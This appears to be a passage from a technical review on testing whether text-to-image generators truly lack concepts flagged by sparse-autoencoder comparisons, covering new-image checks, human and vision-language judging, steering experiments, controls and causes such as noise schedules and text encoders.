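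No one seems to have run either test on the SAE comparison that found the bird feeders. Both would take fairly little extra work, because the reference photographs and the SAE stay the same.

### New pictures of bird feeders and DVDs

Planted gaps test the method in general, but checking a particular flagged concept requires new images. The first set of images may exaggerate the concept's shortage by chance, and many of the captions may not have mentioned it. Bohacek and colleagues checked two concepts this way: bird feeders, flagged in Kandinsky, and glossy DVD discs, flagged in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They had ChatGPT-4o write 50 prompts highlighting each concept and generated five images per prompt. They ranked the images by how strongly the same SAE detected the concept, then reviewed all of them by hand.

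| Prompts | Kandinsky | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | Fails, with an occasional string or holder | Draws it |
| Glossy DVD disc | Draws it | Fails, with an occasional round hole |

They write that the flagged generators "generally failed to generate the full concept", but don't give the number of successes for any generator.

Even no successes at all would leave some room for doubt. If a generator draws a complete feeder with probability $r$, and the 250 images are independent, the probability of getting none is $(1-r)^{250}$. This falls to 5% when

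$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 0.012$$

The true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 generated pictures would probably include at least one feeder.

The images aren't fully independent, however, because five of them share each prompt. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images from the same prompt, 50 prompts with five images each are worth about

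$$\frac{250}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho = 0.5$ that is 83, and the upper limit rises to about 3.5%. If all five images from a prompt always succeeded or failed together, only the 50 prompts would count, and the limit would be about 6%. Using 250 different prompts with one image each would avoid this loss. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones ChatGPT wrote, and a different style of prompt might work better.

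For most users, a success rate of 6% or less on prompts that name the object is still a failure. The result supports the claim that Kandinsky is bad at drawing feeders, but not the claim that it can never draw one.

### The same SAE twice

Checking a gap with the same SAE that found it is circular. If the feeder feature doesn't respond to the way Kandinsky draws feeders, it will be as weak on the 250 new pictures as it was on the original 10,000, and this will seem to confirm the gap. New images reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a systematic error in the feature.

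The review by hand largely avoids this problem, because Bohacek and colleagues looked at every image, including those that the SAE ranked low. But they don't mention hiding which generator made each image, or having a written rule for what counted as a complete feeder. Someone who expects Kandinsky to fail might reject a borderline feeder that they would accept from Stable Diffusion.

Comparing the two generators adds a useful control. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew bird feeders, so the feeder prompts could work. Kandinsky failed on those prompts but drew the DVDs that Stable Diffusion couldn't, which counts against blaming its failure on a weaker model or on lower guidance (if this test used the same settings as the main comparison). At least part of the result must therefore depend on the specific pairing of concept and generator.

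Still, these are only two concepts from a dictionary of 32,000. They show that the method can find real failures, but we can't estimate from them what share of the flagged concepts are real failures.

### Adding control concepts

A fuller check would test a random sample of the flagged features that have reliable names, instead of the clearest examples. If the generator failed on 24 of 30 sampled concepts, the diagnosis would be right for 80% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. That interval is wide, but the result would be far more informative than two examples.

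The sample should also include concepts that the method didn't flag, preferably ones that are about as common and as large in the picture as the flagged ones. If the generator fails on 80% of the flagged concepts but also on 20 of 30 unflagged ones, the list does little to separate weak concepts from the rest. Failures on unflagged concepts also show which gaps the comparison missed.

These controls would also show how much a feature weakens on generated pictures that do contain its concept. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found that such weakening is common in InceptionV3, an image classifier they trained to recognise scenes. They labelled neurons in its last hidden layer with concepts, then had Stable Diffusion models make a counterpart for each photograph from a list of its objects. When a neuron's concept matched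 an object in the photograph, the neuron activated more strongly on the photograph in 66% of pairs. The figure rose to 74% in a second experiment, where the generator started from the photograph itself and kept most of its layout.

In the first experiment, the generator may have left out some of the objects. That is less likely in the second, where the effect was larger, so the neurons probably respond to something besides the objects. Blur and JPEG compression didn't fully explain the difference. DINOv2's features may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to compare the drop in the feeder feature with the drops in unflagged features. If features for objects that the generator clearly draws weaken by 20% and the feeder feature weakens by 25%, there is little evidence of a gap.

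Part of this effect can also be measured without generating any images. In many generators, the autoencoder that compresses and expands images leaves faint traces. *Déjà VAE* (2026), which describes a detector of generated images, passes real photographs through such an autoencoder to get copies with the same content plus the traces. It also makes blurred copies that lose the same amount of detail without going through the autoencoder. Both kinds of copy could be run through the SAE. If the feeder feature weakens on the autoencoder's copies but not on the blurred ones, it responds to the traces. This test wouldn't detect a bias towards tidy compositions, because the copies keep the photograph's composition.

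### Detectors and vision-language judges

To avoid the circularity, something other than the SAE should decide whether a new image shows the concept. An object detector trained on labelled photographs would work, as long as it doesn't use DINOv2's activations. For concepts that no detector covers, researchers increasingly use a vision-language model as a judge. Such judges can check thousands of pictures cheaply, but they miss many errors.

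Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested four models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. They made over 4,000 altered cases, of which 2,363 were generated images. In most of these, they edited a good image to introduce an error, such as an extra object or a shadow pointing towards the light, and people confirmed that the edit made the image worse. When the judges scored each image separately with a simple prompt, 46–55% of the errors left the score unchanged. The judges missed the fewest errors, 18–26%, when they were shown both images and compared them on set criteria.

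The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The cases also include 519 edits that don't contradict the prompt, for which the judges should have treated the two images as equal. In direct comparisons without set criteria, the judges did not treat the images as equal in 65–80% of these cases. They correctly preferred the original over a version with a real error in only 64–69% of cases. Some of their correct answers may therefore come from preferring unedited images rather than noticing the error.

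Deciding whether a picture contains a bird feeder should be easier than scoring its overall quality, so the error rate may well be lower. But the question should leave out the generator's prompt. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judges often make little use of the image and favour the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. They studied judgements of text answers, not generated images, but a judge given the prompt "a red bird feeder in the snow" might similarly report a feeder that isn't there.

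If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of the feeders and wrongly reports one in a share $f$ of the pictures without any. If the generator's true rate is $r$, the judge will report feeders in a share

$$q = s\,r + f(1 - r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For example, if $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.03$, the judge will report feeders in about 72% of the pictures from a generator that draws them 90% of the time, and in 3% of the pictures from one that never draws them. Those two generators are easy to tell apart, but it would be very hard to tell a true rate of 0% from 1%, because the judge would report 3% and 3.8%. To show that successes are that rare, people have to look at the pictures.

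$s$ and $f$ should be estimated separately for each generator, using pictures that people have labelled, because a judge might easily recognise the feeders in Stable Diffusion's pictures but miss the stranger ones in Kandinsky's.

### Labels, seeds and guidance

For the human labels, the researcher should mix pictures from all the generators with some real photographs and hide where each one came from. Two people should label each picture independently, without seeing the prompts, using a written rule that separates complete feeders from partial ones. Without that rule, some people would count Kandinsky's strings and holders as successes and others would count them as failures. The real photographs are a check on the labels, because someone who misses feeders in photographs will miss them in generated pictures too.

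Each picture should start from a new random seed, which sets its starting noise. Every generator should run at the same range of guidance settings, such as 2, 4, 7.5 and 10. If Kandinsky generates feeders at 7.5 but not at its original 4.0, a user can fix the shortage by raising the guidance, without changing the model. The researcher should report every setting's results, because picking the best one afterwards would make a generator look better by chance.

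The number of pictures needed depends on the size of the difference. Twenty per generator are plenty to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 5%. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes nearly 400 per generator, even if every picture comes from a different prompt.

Once people have labelled the pictures, the researcher can bring the SAE back in and compare its feature with the labels.

| Feeder feature on the new pictures | What people see | Most likely explanation |
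|---|---|---|
| Weak | No feeder | The generator fails to draw feeders on request |
| Weak | A feeder | The feature doesn't respond well to generated feeders |
| Strong | No feeder | The feature responds to something else, such as hanging objects |
| Strong | A feeder | The generator draws feeders when the prompt names them |

In the last case, the generator may still leave feeders out when the caption doesn't mention them. To check, the researcher can generate new pictures from such captions and have people count the feeders in those pictures and in the original photographs.

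## Testing whether the generator still holds a concept it does not draw

Human labels can show that Kandinsky fails to draw a bird feeder even when the prompt includes one, but not whether its weights are able to produce one. Researchers test this by steering the generator, which means changing its activations while it makes the picture. If a feeder then appears, that is evidence that the weights can produce one, although the change itself may have supplied the information about feeders.

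### Scarce, tied and unnamed shapes

The most controlled evidence comes from Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, who used pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes. Each shape is a circle, triangle or square, and the two always differ in colour (red, green or blue), which gives 54 combinations. The full training set had 1,000 pictures of each combination, with captions that named both colours and both shapes. The researchers then damaged this set in one of three ways: they made a concept scarce, left concepts out of the captions, or changed the pictures so that two concepts only ever appeared together. For each version, they trained four small generators, differing only in random seed, and used classifiers to check whether the generated pictures showed the right combination.

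They compared prompting with two kinds of steering. One kind adds a vector $v$ to the encoded prompt $e$. The other adds a vector to the activations in the bottleneck, the middle of the U-Net, where the grid is smallest. To find $v$, they take pictures of the target combination, add noise $\epsilon$ as in ordinary training, and adjust $v$ until the generator predicts the noise as well as it can:

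$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(I_t,\ t,\ e + v)\rVert^2$$

The generator's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. With the undamaged training set, prompting and steering through the prompt both succeeded more than 90% of the time. Steering in the bottleneck became less accurate the more of the picture it had to change.

The full training set has 18,000 pictures with a red shape at the back, a third of the total, but success fell steeply only when there were fewer than about 540 such pictures. Below that point, success fell less with steering than with prompting. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts for one failed, but steering through the prompt still produced a square in front more than half the time. The training pictures for these generators showed squares only at the back, with a corner or side hidden, so the generators had to complete the shape as well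 as move it forward.

In another version, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. Afterwards, prompts could not reliably produce one concept without the other, such as a blue triangle or a green circle, but steering through the prompt did so with moderately high accuracy. When the researchers added some blue shapes that weren't circles, accuracy on them rose quickly, and accuracy on circles of other colours tended to rise too.

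Steering helped much less when the captions left concepts out. If the training captions named fewer than two of the four concepts, average accuracy fell below 0.30, even with steering. A generator that got the front shape right and randomised everything else would succeed one time in 18. These generators had trained on the same balanced pictures as before and still drew all the colours and shapes, but they drew the ones the captions did not name more or less at random.

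The researchers found the same thing with CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. When the training captions didn't mention hats, requests for a person with or without a hat succeeded about half the time, the rate expected by chance. The generator could plainly draw hats, but neither prompting nor steering could reliably produce one on request. This is a good reason not to read much into failed steering, since a concept can appear regularly in a generator's pictures and still not respond to the vector.

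### When the vector brings the concept with it

Successful steering has the opposite problem: it doesn't prove that the generator already held the concept, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each vector to pictures of what they wanted drawn. A vector added to the encoded prompt has 5,120 numbers, compared with 12,288 in one of the small pictures. It can't just store a picture, since the same vector has to work for shapes in many positions. But it might encode how to assemble a square in front, even if the generator had never learned to draw one.

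The experiment with incomplete captions is some evidence against this. The researchers again fitted vectors to pictures of the target, including some of the same size as in the other experiments, and the vectors mostly failed. If a fitted vector could easily supply whatever a generator lacked, these should have worked too. The comparison is imperfect, because a generator trained on bare captions may also respond less to anything added to the encoded prompt.

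The length of the steering vector may also help show whether the generator still holds a concept. In the bottleneck, steering succeeded less often for targets that needed a longer vector. A concept that appears with a short vector is probably closer to what the generator already does, so it makes sense to report the length along with the success rate.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion 1.5, using vectors fitted to 200 pictures of each target. This improved its pictures of beakers. Most people who were supposed to walk left did not turn around, and a few turned to the right, although none of the 200 pictures showed that. Black-and-white rainbows sometimes came out as grey arcs and sometimes as wood grain.

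The captions in Stable Diffusion's training data may explain why the walkers were harder than the beakers. About 52,000 English captions in LAION contain the word "beaker". Over 3.45 million contain "walking", but only 431 include "walking left". Many of the photographs must show people walking left, so this looks like the problem of incomplete captions again. But the researchers fitted these vectors for only 13 steps, compared with 5,000 for the shapes, so longer fitting might have turned the walkers too. The beakers are weak evidence of a hidden ability, because Stable Diffusion drew some from the plain prompt and steering mainly made it do so more often.

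### The same generator before and after learning

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* has a better control because it follows generators through training. Park and colleagues trained them on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue ones. The generators received numbers for colour and size instead of captions. The researchers computed directions for "blue" and "large" from each generator's encoding of those numbers, without using any pictures of small blue circles. They then steered the generator by adding the blue direction and subtracting the large one.

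Steering began working at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts began working at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Exaggerated prompts, which specified a bluer blue than any in training, began working at about the same point as steering.

None of these methods worked before 6,000 steps. If the added directions had been enough to make a small blue circle, they should have done so at 3,000 steps as well, so something in the generator had to change first. The early failures also count against the possibility that the researchers, who tried several strengths for each direction, found a lucky one.

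The researchers got a similar result with faces. They left women in hats out of the training pictures, and prompts never produced them within two million training steps. Steering did produce them, and its accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps.

In both cases, the generator had already learned the parts and only had to combine them. Kandinsky has trouble with a whole object, and it may not have learned some of the parts. Its users also can't repeat this test without copies of the model from early in its training.

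### Making a feature stronger

An SAE trained on the generator provides directions from the generator's own activations. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used such features to change the mix of people that a generator draws. They applied their method, DiffLens, to the U-Net bottleneck of Stable Diffusion and of P2, a generator that draws faces without a prompt.

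Their SAEs had about 4,000 to 5,000 features. To find the ones connected with, say, gender, they trained a small classifier to predict from the bottleneck's activations whether the face would look male or female. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to that prediction. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $s'_i$ is a baseline such as zero, and $F$ is the classifier's probability for "male", the contribution is

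$$S_i = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to the feature as all the features rise together from the baseline to their actual strengths. A feature with strength 2, a baseline of 0 and an average slope of 0.1 contributes 0.2. The researchers added up each feature's contributions over 1,000 generated faces and kept the 30 highest-scoring features. The features for gender included short hair, moustaches and a side-on pose. The researchers then multiplied the strengths of the chosen features during generation, by about 1.4 for gender and by up to 5 for some racial groups.

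P2 ordinarily generates about three male faces for every seven female ones, and the researchers could reverse that ratio. They measured imbalance as the distance between the classes' average shares and equal shares, so 0 means perfect balance. If every face fell into one class, the score would be 0.71 with two classes, 0.82 with three and 0.87 with four.

| Attribute | P2, before | P2, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
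|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age (3 classes) | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race (4 classes) | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used prompts for four occupations. The gender scores correspond to a split of roughly 90 to 10 before and 53 to 47 after. Race was harder to balance in both generators, and another method, which learns one direction per group without an SAE, balanced race better in Stable Diffusion (0.175). All the scores depend on a program that sorts faces by appearance. For age and race, part of the balance also comes from outside the generator, because the researchers randomly picked a group for each batch of pictures and strengthened only that group's features.

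DiffLens is good evidence that these generators represent more than their usual output shows, since it multiplies feature activity that is already there. But multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so the method suits a concept that the generator draws too rarely, such as male faces in P2, and can't bring out one whose feature never activates.

### Finding a concept and changing it

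DiffLens also shows that features that respond to a concept may not control it. When Shi, Li and colleagues picked the most active features instead of those with the highest contributions, P2's gender score worsened from 0.226 to 0.303. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* reports earlier work that found the same mismatch in language models.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests this gap using four existing SAE methods for removing objects from generated pictures, three on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL Turbo. All four find the features for an object, such as a horse, and apply a negative multiplier to them. The paper compares these with a method that uses the same features only to locate the horse. This method marks every patch where one of those features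 is more active than average, adds the neighbouring patches, and overwrites them all with activations copied from elsewhere in the same picture.

| SAE method | Pictures with visible faults, when pushing against the features | Pictures with visible faults, when copying patches |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 61% | 8% |

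A vision-language model judged the faults and found them in only 1–2% of ordinary pictures. People who looked at a smaller set saw an even bigger difference between the two approaches (90.7% against 10% for SAEmnesia). At typical strengths, pushing against the features had sent between 19% and 84% of activation values outside their normal range, depending on the method. Copied patches mostly avoid this because they come from the generator's own activations.

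On Stable Diffusion, copying patches removed the object in 85–94% of pictures, so the features must have located it fairly well. But they didn't catch all of it, since SAeUron's success fell from 85% to 49% without the neighbouring patches. On SDXL Turbo, copying patches gave cleaner pictures than the other approach, but both left the object recognisable in about 86% of them.

These experiments remove objects, whereas a diagnosis needs to add one, but the same warning probably applies. If a researcher strengthens Kandinsky's feeder feature and gets a grey smear, the change may have been too strong for the later layers, whether or not Kandinsky holds the concept of a feeder. Smaller changes can avoid this damage. DiffLens used multipliers mostly well below the strengths that cause it, and P2's image quality stayed about the same.

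Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, had some success adding an attribute to an object. To turn a dress red, for example, they added a single SAE feature's direction to the patches that showed the dress. At best, this gave 86% of the improvement they got from a direction computed from a picture that already had the attribute. They chose the best strength for the added direction separately for each picture, which inflates the result. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the unwanted changes elsewhere without making the dress any redder.

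Their method for finding features wouldn't help much with bird feeders. It describes each feature by the generated images that activate it most, and leaves out any feature active in fewer than 64 images. If Kandinsky has a feeder feature, the images that activate it show string.

### The random-direction control

A strong enough push in any direction will change a picture, and some of the changes may happen to look like the desired object. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random directions. If $h$ is the generator's activation at some position, $v$ is the direction for feeders and $u$ is a random direction, they compare

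$$h + c\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} \qquad \text{with} \qquad h + c\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

at the same layer and denoising steps, with the same prompts and starting noise. Both changes have length $c$. Suppose that $v$ puts feeders in 30 of 100 pictures, and that none of 50 random directions puts them in more than one. If $v$ were no better than a random direction, it would come out on top only one time in 51, or about 2%.

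*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows on language models why this control needs care. When three related features of a small Qwen model were suppressed together, some of its recipes and car-repair instructions turned into placeholder text (7 of 72 answers). Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the effect depended on the direction. But the random directions also cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A comparison with no steering would have mixed up the damage that any steering causes with the effect of these features.

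They also found that a feature's name may not describe what it does. One feature was most active where the model explained that it was only an AI. When they strengthened the feature moderately, the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Similarly, a feature named "bird feeder" in an image generator could add a garden or a bird to the picture without adding a feeder.

Two pushes of equal length can still change a picture by very different amounts. Yeung and colleagues therefore compared steering methods at equal visible change, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, and found no clear difference between the SAE designs they tested. A random direction is also a weak baseline. In a space of 1,280 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given feature is typically about 0.03, so it overlaps very little with anything the generator uses. Other features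 from the same dictionary, such as those for lanterns or flowerpots, would be a tougher comparison.

None of these controls can show whether the vector supplied the concept. A random vector contains no information about feeders, so it will fail in any generator, including one that has never learned what a feeder looks like. A vector fitted to photographs of feeders needs a different control, such as an object designed after Kandinsky was trained. If vectors fitted to photographs of that object make Kandinsky draw it, the method can supply a concept the generator lacks, and getting feeders in the same way is much weaker evidence that Kandinsky already held the concept.

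### Steering Kandinsky towards a feeder

Nobody seems to have tried to steer Kandinsky towards a bird feeder. The steering vector could come from several sources, which would support different conclusions.

| Source of the vector | What success would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to photographs of feeders | The weights can produce a feeder if something pushes them the right way | The photographs may have supplied the shape |
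| Difference in activations between prompts with and without "bird feeder" | The prompt already has the right effect, but too weakly | The difference may contain only string and garden scenery |
| One of Kandinsky's own features, made stronger | Kandinsky represents feeders, but too weakly to draw them | The feature has to be active already, and someone has to recognise it |
| Activations recorded while Kandinsky processes a noisy photograph of a feeder | Kandinsky can detect a feeder and draw one from what it detects | The outline may come from the photograph |

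Shi, Wei and colleagues audited models from which concepts had been erased. They warn that an added direction can itself carry the concept, and that a failed test applies only to the direction and strength used.

The researcher can estimate how much either outcome is worth by trying the same method on concepts where the answer is known. One group would be objects that Kandinsky draws on request, with their names left out of the prompt. Let $s$ be the share of these that steering brings out. The other group would be newly designed objects that Kandinsky can't have learned, and $f$ the share of these that steering also produces. Success with feeders is then

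$$\frac{s}{f}$$

times as likely if Kandinsky holds the concept as if it doesn't. Failure is

$$\frac{1 - f}{1 - s}$$

times as likely if Kandinsky lacks the concept as if it holds it.

Suppose steering works for 40% of the known objects and 2% of the new ones. Success with feeders would be strong evidence that Kandinsky holds the concept, because it would be 20 times as likely if that were true. Failure would be only about 1.6 times as likely if Kandinsky lacks the concept, so someone who began with even odds would end up about 62% sure that it is missing. For failure to be equally informative, steering would have to work for about 95% of the known objects. Failure might be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because objects that Kandinsky draws on request are probably easier to steer towards than one it holds but can't be prompted to draw.

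## Explaining why a concept is missing

Steering can show that Kandinsky's weights can produce a feeder, but not why ordinary prompts fail to produce one. The concept may be lost at any of several stages, which the table lists in order from the collection of training images to the last round of training. "Finished-image features" come from an SAE that reads finished images through an external encoder, and "internal features" come from an SAE on the generator's own activations. The patterns in the table are predictions from how generators work. Nobody seems to have introduced each cause into a generator and checked which features changed.

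| Cause | Expected pattern in SAE features | Causes that look the same | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training images | Finished-image feature weak whether or not the prompt names the concept; internal feature faint or absent | A denoiser that can't draw it | Retrain with more images of the concept and change nothing else |
| Captions that never name it | Finished-image feature near its normal rate when prompts leave the concept out, and no stronger when they name it | The text encoder | Retrain on the same images with fuller captions |
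| A text encoder that doesn't represent it | As above, and adding the word barely changes internal features | Captions | Decode the text encoder's output without using the denoiser |
| A denoiser that can't draw it | Finished-image feature weak for every wording, seed and setting; internal features may respond to the word and then fade | Few training images | Retrain the denoiser differently on the same data, alongside an unchanged control |
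| Guidance and sampling settings | Finished-image feature weak at some settings and normal at others | Preference training | Run the same weights at other settings |
| Preference training | Finished-image feature normal before this training and weak after it | High guidance | Compare both versions at the same settings |

Poor captions and a poor text encoder look alike because both leave the word without a useful link to the picture, although the denoiser may have learned the object well from the images. The face generator that drew hats, but not on request, had this problem. Scarce images and a weak denoiser are harder to tell apart, since scarcity is one reason a denoiser may never learn to draw something. The practical question is whether more images would fix the problem.

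### White areas of documents

All four generators suppressed the white areas of documents. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that limits of the architecture or biases in the training data may explain this, but they didn't test either explanation.

A concept is unlikely to be missing simply because LAION-5B contains too few images of it. To pass the count test, a suppressed feature has to be active in at least 20 of the 10,000 sampled images, which corresponds to about 10 million images in LAION-5B. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimates that Stable Diffusion begins to imitate a person's face or an artist's style after between 112 and 527 images. But developers filter LAION before training, and a filter that favours attractive pictures would remove many scans and screenshots. Running the reference images through the same filter would show whether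 the white-paper feature becomes rare. For the text on a page, *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, reports that models trained without text-rich images are worse at rendering text.

Captions rarely mention blank paper, which could explain why generators leave it out by default, but not why it is missing in the published example, where the caption mentioned the white area. The text encoder is also unlikely to be the cause, because "white" is a common word and the four generators don't share an encoder (Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, and PixArt uses the language model T5).

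For Stable Diffusion, there is good evidence that the fault lies in how the denoiser learned. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, noticed that its pictures always had medium brightness, even for prompts like "a white background". They traced this to the noisiest step of training, where the network's input should be pure noise but is actually

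$$I_T = 0.068\,I_0 + 0.998\,\epsilon$$

A 7% trace of the original image $I_0$ is enough to reveal the image's overall brightness. For a 512-pixel picture, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed 64 × 64 grid, so each channel has 4,096 values. The noise in those values averages to zero, give or take about 0.016. If a bright picture's channel has an average of 1, the trace shifts the noisy channel's average by 0.068, more than four times that variation. The network learns to rely on this shift. Generation starts without an image, so the average is close to zero, and the network treats that as a sign of medium brightness. In another common noise schedule, the image is scaled by 0.006 instead of 0.068, so the same picture would shift the average by less than half the variation from noise.

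Lin and colleagues then trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same filtered LAION images for 50,000 steps. One kept the original design. For the other, they changed the noise schedule so that the last step contained only noise. They also changed what that copy predicts, since estimating the noise is trivial when the input is pure noise. The copy with the original design still failed to draw plain white and plain black backgrounds, while the corrected copy drew them. Both copies used the same guidance, sampler and seeds in the published examples. Neither those settings nor more training on the same data was therefore enough to fix the problem. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures rather than measured success rates. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes the same flaw in SDXL, and a similar correction that let it draw "completely black".

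If this is why Stable Diffusion suppresses white paper, the gap should depend on the brightness of the whole picture. A scan that is white from edge to edge should lose its white, but a small white label in a dark photograph should keep it. Sorting the existing 10,000 pairs by the brightness of the real image would test this. A more direct test is to start generation from 0.068 times a compressed white page plus 0.998 times noise, instead of from pure noise. White areas should then appear, and an image prompted as a night scene should come out too bright.

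The gap appears in plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, so preference training isn't needed to produce it. But the noise schedule may not explain the gap in all four generators. If PixArt or Kandinsky was trained with a schedule that leaves almost no trace of the image, its missing white must have another cause, or the SAE feature must respond only to perfectly even white.

Newer generators still have some trouble with plain colour. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for pictures of a single named colour. Unevenness was 0.064 for the original Flux, 0.044 for Flux.2 and 0.006 for GPT-Image-2, where 0 is perfectly even. GPT-Image-2 was no better than the open Flux.2 at matching the shade, though a colour name covers a range of shades. Li and colleagues attribute the trouble to a learned preference for attractive, complex images. Their fine-tuning experiment suggests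 that training examples also matter. In a related test with exact colour codes, 3,000 training steps on plain colours reduced the original Flux's unevenness from 0.044 to 0.004.

### Is the text encoder or the denoiser at fault?

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on missing objects in general. It tested two versions of Flux (Schnell and Dev), SDXL Turbo and SANA on 1,053 prompts containing 3,891 different items, such as "pelican" or "Golden Gate Bridge". A text encoder splits each item into tokens and outputs one vector per token. Kaplan and colleagues kept the vector of one token, replaced all the others with vectors for blank padding, and generated a picture. A vision-language model then judged whether the picture showed the item. Of the three tokens in "pelican", only "lic" produced a pelican.

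On Flux Schnell, the model used for the main results, 89% of items had at least one token that could produce the item by itself. When no single token could, the item was also missing from 88% of pictures generated from all its tokens together, and it was usually missing from the picture for the full prompt.

The 88% figure doesn't show which component failed, because the denoiser drew the test pictures. If the denoiser couldn't draw a tuba, no token would produce one, however well the text encoder represented tubas. Kaplan and colleagues therefore examined the missing items without the denoiser. They applied Patchscopes to T5, Flux's main text encoder. Patchscopes has a language model describe an internal vector in words. In 67% of cases the description was accurate, so the failure probably came later, in the denoiser. In the other 33% it was wrong or incomplete, which suggests that the text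 encoder failed.

The 67% may overstate what the text encoder captures. The description for "tuba" was "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece", which would also fit a trumpet. In a stricter test, someone would have to pick the item from a list of similar ones using only the description. Even a precise description shows only that the information is in the vector, not that the denoiser has learned to use it.

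These percentages don't apply to generators that use CLIP. In SDXL Turbo, 55% of items could not be produced from any single token, because CLIP gathers most of the prompt's meaning in a marker at the end. Images generated from that marker alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. Testing CLIP word by word would therefore make it look much worse than it is. CLIP also has no decoder to turn its vectors into words.

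Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues separates the text encoder's errors from the denoiser's. They collected 110 prompts in which the generator had misread an ambiguous word, such as drawing baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93% of cases, the text encoder's output for the word already had the wrong meaning. They then encoded the word with only its modifiers ("bats fly") and put the resulting vectors into the original prompt's encoding. On Flux Schnell, misreadings fell from 94% to 14%. The denoiser was the same throughout, so most of the fault must have been in the text encoding. Because they chose prompts that had already failed, the result doesn't show how common such errors are. The same swap would be an easy way to test whether the rest of the prompt distorts the meaning of "bird feeder".

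### Objects the generator could have drawn

Sometimes an object is missing from an image even though the text encoder and the denoiser can both handle it. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) studied this in Flux Dev in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, using prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". In Flux, text tokens and image patches exchange information at every layer, so the vectors for "book" change as a book takes shape. Partway through generation, a simple classifier on those vectors classified the object as present or missing with up to 91.0% accuracy.

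Baek and colleagues then computed the average difference between the vectors for missing and present objects, and added it to the vectors of the objects in the prompt. This pushed the vectors further towards "missing", which made the generator draw more of the objects. The score for including all the objects rose from 0.47 to 0.61 across prompts with two to six objects, and from 0.18 to 0.40 for prompts with six.

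The added vectors are unlikely to have supplied the objects, because the same directions were used for every object and could hardly encode a specific shape, such as that of a book. The denoiser must therefore have been able to draw many of the objects it had left out. But these were everyday objects that had to fit together in one picture, while Kandinsky fails even when a feeder is the main subject.

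Sampling can also hide a concept. *ADAPT* (2026) cites earlier work that produced rare concepts by using a few reference images to select the starting noise. A researcher who has tried only a handful of seeds therefore can't conclude that the concept is missing from the weights. Short prompts can have the same effect. According to *i1*, generators trained on long captions do poorly on short prompts, and expanding the prompt largely fixes this. If a feeder appears once a language model has rewritten "bird feeder" as a full description, the generator had learned feeders and the original prompt was too short.

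Preference training is the easiest cause to isolate when the developer has released the version of the model from before it. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods of training Flux Dev to please a model of human preferences. After training with some of these methods, the generator no longer drew known subjects such as the internet meme Big Chungus, and it drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have similar losses, even though its distances to real photographs were shorter after preference training.

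### Giving rare concepts more weight

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tests whether rare concepts improve when they count for more in training. Its researchers trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on 31 million captioned images, once with the ordinary loss and once with a weighted one:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(I_t, t)\rVert^{0.8}\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(I_t, t, \text{caption})\rVert^2$$

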